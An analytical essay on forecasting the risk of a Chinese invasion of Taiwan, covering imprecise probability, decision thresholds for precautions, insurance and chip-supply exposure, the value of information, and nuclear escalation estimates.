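The range given with a forecast may be the spread of a group's opinions. Sentinel, for example, told a reader that the bracketed ranges in its bulletins run from the lowest individual forecast to the highest. That kind of range can only stay the same or widen when more people join, even if the newcomers bring better information. It also doesn't show how unsure each person is, since ten people who all say 4% have no spread but may all be guessing.

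Sentinel's main figure is a geometric mean, which for two forecasts is the square root of their product. If one person says 1% and another says 6.5%, the geometric mean is 2.5%, while the ordinary average is 3.75%.

A range can also be a credible interval, which probably contains the underlying rate, given the data and a prior. With a uniform prior and the 76 years without a landing from 1950 to 2025, there is a 90% chance that the annual rate is between 0.07% and 3.8%. If we count only from 2013, the interval is 0.4% to 19%. Both calculations are correct, but neither includes uncertainty about which prior and starting year to use. Those choices cause much of the disagreement over Taiwan, so a credible interval can also be falsely precise.

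Finally, the forecaster may think that every rate from 1% to 6.5% is compatible with the evidence and see no good reason to treat any of them as more probable than the others.

### Declining to choose a number

Philosophers and statisticians have developed this last idea into a theory called imprecise probability, in which a person's opinion is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the earlier example, a ticket pays a dollar if China invades during 2027. Someone whose set runs from 1% to 6.5% would buy the ticket for less than one cent and sell it for more than 6.5 cents. At three cents they would do neither, whereas someone with a single probability of 3.75% would buy.

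One argument against giving a single figure is that the evidence may be too weak to support one. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability". His examples included the prospect of a European war, and an invasion of Taiwan may be a similar case. Von Sydow concludes that the risk could rise dramatically within ten years or stay at its current low level, depending on one's view of China's intentions, and experts are divided on those intentions. To produce a single figure, a forecaster has to weight the two views, and it is hard to say what evidence would justify the weights.

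The standard objection is that anyone who has to act will use a single number anyway. In 2011, advisers gave President Obama estimates ranging from 30% to 95% for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama complained that the estimates produced "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50% (Friedman and Zeckhauser, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, 2013).

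They offer an example with two urns. You win a prize if you draw a red marble, and the chance is 40% from one urn and 80% from the other, but you don't know which is which. Your chance of winning is the average, 60%. Anyone who acts as if it were lower is giving extra weight to the worse urn. Most people prefer known odds to unknown ones, as Daniel Ellsberg showed, but most decision theorists consider this preference a mistake.

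The urn example works because the two urns are equally likely. A defender of imprecise probability would reply that we have no similar basis for weighting 1% against 6.5%, and that equal weights are one more assumption. That is a fair description of what we know, but it doesn't help much with decisions. A trader can decline to bet at three cents, but a government must either pay for a precaution or go without it. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case across the whole set of probabilities. For most precautions, this means acting as if the risk were 6.5%, so the decision still rests on a single number.

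Forecasters with imprecise opinions can also be slow to learn. Suppose a forecaster's set includes every way of dividing their belief between 1% and 6.5%, including complete certainty in either. The set would stay exactly as wide after any number of peaceful years, because someone who starts out certain of either figure never changes their mind. The forecaster can avoid this by ruling out the most extreme weightings, but that requires judging which weightings are reasonable, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

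For a single decision about 2027, then, the objection is right, and the average is all that matters.

### Why the spread matters over ten years

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to an annual risk of 1% and one of 6.5%, and assumes that whichever is right will stay constant. The forecast for the first year is the average, 3.75%. Over n years, the forecaster should average the chances of peace:

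chance of invasion = 1 − (0.99^n + 0.935^n) ÷ 2

| Period | Equal belief in 1% and 6.5% | Constant 3.75% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| 5 years | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| 10 years | 29.2% | 31.8% |
| 20 years | 46.1% | 53.4% |

The columns diverge because each peaceful year makes the lower rate look more likely, as in the earlier example of a forecaster torn between 1% and 12%. If a forecaster publishes only "3.75% a year", readers may calculate 32% for the decade when the forecaster's own answer is 29%. The gap is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, but it grows with the horizon and with the difference between the two rates.

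The two forecasters differ more when they learn something new. Suppose China takes a preparatory step, such as stopping merchant ships, that is five times as likely if the true rate is 6.5% as if it is 1%. The forecaster who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 83%, which raises the forecast for the following year from 3.75% to about 5.6%. The forecaster who was sure of 3.75% would stay there, unless the step itself made war more likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the most useful thing an analyst can add to a probability is how much new information could change it, because this helps a leader decide whether to act now or wait for more intelligence.

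A range still can't replace a single figure. The 29% is a single figure that a reader planning for the next ten years could use directly, but calculating it requires the spread. A forecaster who wants to be useful at more than one time horizon should therefore publish both a single figure and the spread.

### Writing the forecast out

A headline has room for an event, a deadline and a rounded number, such as "about a 4% chance that China tries to invade Taiwan's main island in 2027". A longer forecast should also state its assumptions and the developments that would change it, as the American directive asks analysts to do. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its verbal forecasts for eight years. Its members objected at first that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they came to accept them and paid closer attention to their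 own judgments.

A forecaster who gave equal weight to 1% and 6.5% could write:

> I put the chance that China tries to land forces on Taiwan's main island and take control of it at about 4% in 2027, and about 30% between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036. An attempt counts even if the fleet sinks on the way, but a blockade, missile strikes or the capture of Kinmen, Matsu or Pratas doesn't count unless China also attempts a landing on the main island by the deadline. These figures give equal weight to a constant risk of 1% a year, which implies a ten-year figure of about 10%, and one of 6.5%, which implies just under 50%. The range reflects my own uncertainty, not a survey of other forecasters or a statistical margin of error. I take the lower rate seriously because China has never attempted such a landing, the crossing is difficult and the navy is short of landing ships. I take the higher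 one seriously because China's forces are improving quickly, the American commitment has become less clear and Xi may give up on peaceful unification. I have good evidence about ships but poor evidence about Xi's intentions. I would raise the ten-year figure if China began building tank landing ships in large numbers or an American president ruled out defending Taiwan, and lower it if Beijing opened serious talks with the government Taiwan elects in January 2028. If China called up reservists or gathered an invasion fleet, I would replace the 2027 figure at once. Otherwise I will review both figures in February 2028.

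## Which decisions depend on the difference?

A company or government needs to know whether the annual risk is 1% or 6.5% only if it would act differently at the two figures. Say a precaution costs C a year and would avert a loss of L if China invaded. At an annual probability of p it saves p × L a year on average, so it is worth buying if

p > C ÷ L

The right-hand side is the threshold, and the buyer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below it.

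The table gives a hypothetical example of three precautions for a company that would lose $1 billion in an invasion. Each would prevent the whole loss, so each would save an average of $10 million a year if the annual risk is 1% and $65 million if it is 6.5%.

| Yearly cost | Threshold | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.2% | Buy | Buy |
| $25 million | 2.5% | Don't buy | Buy |
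| $200 million | 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The difference between 1% and 6.5% changes only the company's decision about the $25 million precaution. Buying it would waste an average of $15 million a year if the annual probability is 1%, while going without it would forgo an average net saving of $40 million a year if the probability is 6.5%. The company could justify the $200 million precaution only by accepting one of the highest published forecasts, such as the 21% or more implied by the Air University analysis.

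### What a war would cost

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output, in an analysis reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026). By June its estimate was a little over 8% of world output, according to *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026), or about $8.8 trillion if both calculations use the same figure for world output.

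| Loss in the first year | Multiplied by 1% | Multiplied by 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| World, February estimate: $10.6 trillion | $106 billion | $689 billion |
| World, June estimate: about $8.8 trillion | $88 billion | $572 billion |
| European Union, June estimate: $2 trillion | $20 billion | $130 billion |

Even the smaller sums would pay for many precautions, but none would prevent the whole loss. The estimates also assume that the United States fights. If it would fight in only half of all invasions, the February figures for a war that includes the United States fall to $53 billion and $345 billion a year. The cost of an invasion in which it stays out would have to be added, but Bloomberg doesn't estimate that separately.

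The February estimate covers losses from missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. Bloomberg assumed that the world would lose Taiwan's 62% share of the most advanced logic chips and that China would halt its own chip exports. Production of advanced electronics outside China would then fall by 75%. Bloomberg also assumed, for simplicity, that the war would last a year. It thinks a few months is plausible, so the estimate may be too high. But the estimate leaves out the loss of Chinese critical minerals and any use of nuclear weapons. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world output.

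The size of the loss is about as uncertain as the probability. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with Cambridge to model a hypothetical geopolitical conflict and estimated a five-year loss of $7.8 trillion to $50 trillion. The highest figure is 6.4 times the lowest, almost the same as the ratio of 6.5% to 1%. Taiwan's share of the chip market also depends on the definition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that the island makes 97% of "high-end chips", according to Hürriyet Daily News, far above Bloomberg's 62%. A buyer who settles on a probability still doesn't know which side of the threshold they are on if their estimate of the loss could vary by a factor of six.

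A blockade could matter more than an invasion. Bloomberg estimates that a year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world output, or about $5.9 trillion. At the 12% annual rate implied by Metaculus's blockade forecast, the expected loss is about $700 billion a year, slightly more than the expected loss from a war with an annual probability of 6.5%. The blockade figure is too high, because Bloomberg expects a blockade to end much sooner than a year. Still, a chip buyer deciding how much stock to hold may have more reason to consider the risk of a blockade than the risk of an invasion.

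### Why the average loss is a poor guide

Multiplying probability by loss makes a 1% chance of losing $1 billion equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million, but a company that can afford to lose $10 million may not survive losing $1 billion. One common way to allow for this is to value a company's wealth by its logarithm, which makes every halving equally bad. Suppose a precaution costs 2% of a company's wealth each year and would prevent an invasion from destroying 90% of it. Comparing average losses, the precaution is worthwhile if the annual probability of invasion is above 2 ÷ 90, or 2.2%, so the decision depends on whether the probability is 1% or several percent. With logarithms, the threshold falls to ln(0.98) ÷ ln(0.1), or 0.9%, and the company should take the precaution in both cases.

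An invasion would also trigger many insurance claims at once. An insurer with 1,000 unrelated policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year and will hardly ever pay more than $20 million. If a single invasion would trigger all 1,000 claims, the expected annual payout is the same, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

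A senior source at a political risk insurer told Global Reinsurance that a war over Taiwan could mean a 5,000% loss ratio, meaning claims worth 50 times the premiums. Ignoring expenses, an insurer whose premiums covered only this risk would break even if the chance of war was 2% a year, or one war every 50 years on average. It would therefore expect a profit if the chance was 1% and a loss if it was 6.5%. Even at 1%, a war would bankrupt the insurer unless it held capital worth about 50 years of premiums.

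Insurers have concentrated on limiting their possible losses. In January 2023 Lloyd's asked its members to work out their exposure to a naval quarantine, the seizure of outlying islands and an attempt to take Taiwan by force. Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s of London Leads Insurers Tightening Taiwan Cover as Conflict Risks Rise* (2023) reports that Lloyd's took no view on how likely these were. One underwriter said the only question was when China would use nuclear weapons, while others called the exercise a waste of time because there would never be a war. Underwriters can count the insured ships in Taiwanese ports without knowing the probability of a war, but Global Reinsurance blames these disagreements for the inconsistent answers Lloyd's received.

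Lloyd's said the exercise would not affect how much capital its members had to hold, but many insurers cut back anyway. Hiscox, which had already run its own simulations, tightened its policy wording to avoid taking on risks by accident, and others excluded Taiwan altogether. A manager at the broker Marsh said in Carrier Management (2023) that the political violence cover available for Taiwan had fallen by perhaps half or more by the end of 2023.

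In May 2026 the consultancy Verisk Maplecroft began offering insurers a model that estimates each country's chance of war over the next 12 months. Verisk says the model would have put Iran's chance at 66% in early January, about seven weeks before the war there began (Carrier Management, 2026). One success on past data is little evidence that the model can distinguish 1% from 6.5%.

Marine insurers can manage without a long-range forecast because they can change their prices quickly. Soon after the Iran war began, Lloyd's underwriters were quoting up to 1% of a ship's value for one voyage through the Strait of Hormuz. Under the threshold rule, a shipowner should pay 1% only if the chance of losing the ship on that voyage is above 1%, whatever next year's risk is. This leaves aside partial damage and the owner's fear of ruin.

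Chip buyers can't adjust so quickly. A chip plant that takes four years to build and then runs for ten helps only if the invasion comes during those ten years. The chance of that is 9.2% if the annual probability is 1%, and 37.4% if it is 6.5%. The plant is therefore about four times as likely to be useful at the higher rate, even though the rate itself is 6.5 times as high. The higher rate also implies a 24% chance that China invades before the plant opens, which gives the buyer more reason to stockpile chips in the meantime.

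Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that American officials had been pressing Silicon Valley for years to rely less on Taiwan. In July 2023 the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm heard at a classified briefing that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Tim Cook of Apple said afterwards that he slept "with one eye open", according to the account quoted by 9to5Mac. If a plant took four years to build, one started on the day of the briefing would have opened in mid-2027.

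Apple and Nvidia have since agreed to buy chips made in Arizona by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company announced the additional investment in December 2026. According to TechSpot, projects already under way earlier that year would raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still produce only about 10% of the world's chips. Apple's and Nvidia's purchases don't show how likely they think an invasion is, because Washington was also pushing them to buy American chips.

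Defence planners have long lead times too, and for them the probability of war and the loss from it can rise together. Leonard reports that the war with Iran used up a large part of America's weapons stocks. Low stocks make a war over Taiwan both more tempting for Beijing and more damaging for the United States. In an invented example, stocks are full half the time and low the other half. When they are full, the annual risk is 1% and a war would cost $5 trillion. When they are low, the risk is 6.5% and the cost is $10 trillion. Multiplying the average risk by the average cost gives $281 billion a year, but the true expected loss is $350 billion, so a planner who uses only averages will spend too little on ammunition.

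### A chain that ends in nuclear war

Some people care about the invasion risk mainly because an invasion could lead to nuclear war. In *Formosa*, Joel McGuire and Ottinger argue that philanthropists should look for ways to prevent a war over Taiwan. McGuire, who did the analysis, multiplies a 37% chance of an invasion within ten years by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the war then turns nuclear, which gives about a 0.9% chance that an invasion in that period leads to nuclear war.

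The 37% is a crowd forecast from Metaculus. The 50% is McGuire's own figure, lower than the crowd's 62%, and the 5% is his guess. He thinks the true figure could be below 5% because past fighting between nuclear powers, such as the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, stayed conventional. It could be higher because an American strike on Chinese anti-ship missiles might also hit nuclear ones, and each side could then misread the other's response.

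He compares the guess with two other estimates. Sentinel's forecasters gave about a 1% chance that a conflict between India and Pakistan would turn nuclear, and Hellman's 2021 estimate for crises like the Cuban missile crisis was 6.7%. Neither estimate is for a war between the United States and China. The table keeps McGuire's 50% for American intervention and changes the other two numbers.

| Chance of invasion within ten years | 1% chance of escalation | 5% | 6.7% |
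|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (1% a year) | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| 37% (McGuire's input) | 0.19% | 0.93% | 1.2% |
| 48.9% (6.5% a year) | 0.24% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

A low invasion risk with a 5% chance of escalation gives the same nuclear risk, 0.24%, as a high invasion risk with a 1% chance. Someone who learned that the annual invasion risk was exactly 6.5% could still only put the nuclear risk between 0.24% and 1.6%, because the chance of escalation would be as uncertain as before. There is therefore no point in working out whether the first term should be 37% or 38%.

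The disagreement over the invasion risk doesn't affect McGuire's proposal much either. He thinks even a limited nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. If one killed 100 million, the expected toll over the decade would be about 240,000 deaths at a 0.24% risk and 1.2 million at 1.2%. Either would justify a modest research programme that had a real chance of reducing the danger. It is harder to judge whether the programme would have that chance, and none of the three probabilities helps answer that.

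### Acting without settling the number

Some precautions are worth buying at any plausible probability because they also help with other problems. If a precaution has other benefits worth B a year, the threshold falls to (C − B) ÷ L. A second chip supplier that costs $25 million a year and would avert a $1 billion loss in an invasion has a threshold of 2.5%. If the supplier also saves an average of $20 million a year from earthquakes, ordinary shortages and price rises, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the company should pay for it at either forecast.

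Recorded Future's *The Risk of a Taiwan Invasion Is Rising Fast* (2025) judged an invasion unlikely in 2025 and 2026 but told businesses to start preparing anyway. Its advice includes finding suppliers outside Asia and keeping encrypted backups offline. The backups would also protect against ordinary criminals. It also recommends buying a geopolitical intelligence service. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so that recommendation deserves more suspicion than the one about backups.

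*The Insurance Trigger* (Tang) proposes that governments guarantee insurance for ships serving Taiwan. Tang notes that when insurers withdrew war cover in the Persian Gulf in 2026, tanker transits fell within days from 138 to under eight. The withdrawal can't have been the only cause, since there was a war and some cover was still available at a high price. But a guarantee costs little until someone claims on it, and it could keep ships sailing during a quarantine, which would otherwise put pressure on Taiwan without any fighting.

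The invented company might instead commit in stages, paying $5 million a year to test another supplier's chips and reserve some capacity, rather than $25 million a year for a full second supply. It would then switch suppliers if war looked close. If warning came early enough in 60% of invasions, the plan would avert an average loss of $600 million per invasion, and the threshold would be 5 ÷ 600, or about 0.8%. The plan would therefore be barely worthwhile at an annual probability of 1%. If false alarms cost more than $1 million a year on average, the threshold would rise above 1%.

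Staged plans depend on warning, and analysts disagree about how much there would be. Grazier and colleagues think China would have almost no chance of hiding its preparations. The Bloomberg analysis, reprinted in Insurance Journal, says China could conceal a mobilisation or pass it off as something else. If warning came early enough in only 20% of cases, the threshold for the $5 million plan would rise to 2.5%, the same as for the full second supply. A buyer choosing between the two plans may learn more by studying satellite coverage than by trying to decide whether the probability is 1% or 6.5%.

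The buyer also has to decide in advance what will count as a warning and how to respond to it. Lists of indicators such as Janes' help only with identifying warnings. The European Union has had difficulty agreeing on responses. On 17 January 2026 a Chinese military drone flew over Pratas. EU officials had rehearsed this kind of incursion three years earlier, but according to Leonard they still had no response. Decisions need agreement among 27 governments, and Cyprus, which then held the rotating presidency, routinely vetoed any discussion of Taiwan.

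Another EU exercise taught its participants about the size of a possible loss rather than its probability. In the scenario, Taiwan's chip exports had fallen by half. The Europeans expected to cope until delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the Americans would get all the remaining chips. Europe should therefore plan for a much larger loss than its officials had thought, and any precaution that would reduce that loss is worth taking at a lower probability of invasion.

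### What more information is worth

A company unsure whether the annual risk is 1% or 6.5% could pay someone to find out. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely and is considering the $25 million precaution. At the average risk of 3.75%, buying the precaution gains $12.5 million a year after costs. If the company could learn the true rate first, it would buy only at 6.5%, so it would have a 50% chance of gaining $40 million a year and otherwise gain nothing, an average of $20 million. Knowing the rate is therefore worth up to $7.5 million a year. It is worth nothing to a company considering either of the other two precautions, because the company would make the same decision at both rates.

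The company can't learn the true rate, but it can gather weaker evidence about it. In the earlier example, a preparatory step such as stopping merchant ships has a 20% chance each year if the true rate is 6.5% and a 4% chance if it is 1%. A year without the step lowers the company's estimate from 3.75% to 3.5%, while seeing the step raises it to about 5.6%. Both are above the 2.5% threshold, so the company should buy the precaution either way. The estimate would fall below 2.5% only after six years without the step, but a company with a 3.6% threshold would decide against the precaution after one such year.

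### When precautions change the probability

A government's decisions may change the risk of an invasion, which an insurer can treat as given. A measure that lowers the probability of war is worth the reduction multiplied by the loss a war would cause, whatever the initial probability. At Bloomberg's February estimate of that loss, the $14 billion arms package that Trump was holding back in May 2026 would pay for itself if it cut the total chance of a US–China war by 0.13 percentage points over its lifetime. That would be a large proportional cut from 1% and a small one from 6.5%, so the starting figure still affects how plausible the benefit is. If the sale would provoke China and raise the probability of war, the package would not be worth buying even at no cost.

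Conditional forecasts appear to measure these effects. On Metaculus, 19 forecasters gave a 10% chance of an invasion by 2035 if China renounces the use of force and 41% if it doesn't. A reader might conclude that persuading Beijing to renounce force would cut the risk by 31 percentage points.

The forecast doesn't support that conclusion, because a government that renounced force would probably have already decided against invading. Suppose Beijing's leaders are equally likely to be patient, with a 10% chance of invading by 2035, or determined, with a 72% chance. Suppose also that only patient leaders would renounce force, and that they would rarely do so. A good forecaster would then say 10% if China renounces force and about 41% if it doesn't, even if the announcement had no effect. If a trade deal got determined leaders to make the same promise, the risk would still be 72%.

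The gap can also mislead in the other direction. Japan might be more likely to promise to defend Taiwan if it saw an invasion coming. Forecasters could then give invasion a higher probability with the promise than without it, even if the promise helps deter China. A question could get closer to cause and effect by specifying that Japan's leaders decide for an unrelated reason, or even by tossing a coin. Anthony Vassalo, director of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, told Carrier Management that its AI model would show policymakers how actions such as sanctions "would shift those probabilities in practice". Ordinary conditional forecasts can't show this without a similar assumption about why policymakers took the action.

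People who think alarm is dangerous want Washington to talk less about war. Han reports in *Washington should lower temperature on Taiwan attack threat, US report says* that Grazier and colleagues argue for calmer language and less defence spending based on an expected invasion. Alarm could raise the risk by making Beijing fear losing its chance. If Chinese leaders thought a military build-up would soon put Taiwan out of reach, they might attack before it was complete, even if they had been content to wait.

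Others worry more about complacency. Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics told Leonard that "Deterrence may be at its weakest point in years", after Trump cast doubt on American support. On this view, reassuring forecasts are dangerous because governments that believe them will put off buying the weapons that would keep the risk low. A 1% forecast may be accurate only if Taiwan and its partners keep acting as if the risk were higher.

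Both effects are plausible because they apply to different kinds of war. Stronger defences should make China less likely to start a war it could postpone, but a sudden build-up or a move towards independence could make it feel forced into one. McGuire and Ottinger suggest cheap defensive weapons for Taiwan, such as mines and small drones, to deter the first kind of war, and a credible promise not to declare independence to avoid the second. Mines in the strait threaten a landing fleet but not the mainland, so they seem less likely than long-range missiles to alarm China. Combining deterrence with reassurance makes more sense than choosing between them, though it would do little to prevent a war that began with an accident at sea.

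Moving chip production out of Taiwan could also affect the probability. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, argues that China should be able to buy from TSMC because depending on the company gives it a reason not to attack. By the same reasoning, new plants in Arizona would reduce U.S. losses from an invasion but might also make the United States less willing to fight, and China might be more likely to invade if it noticed. If the plants cut the loss by 30%, the expected loss would still fall unless they raised the probability by more than 43%, from 1% to 1.43% or from 6.5% to 9.3%. Recorded Future doubts that the chip industry much affects whether or when China would invade. If that is right, the plants are unlikely to raise the probability by nearly that much.
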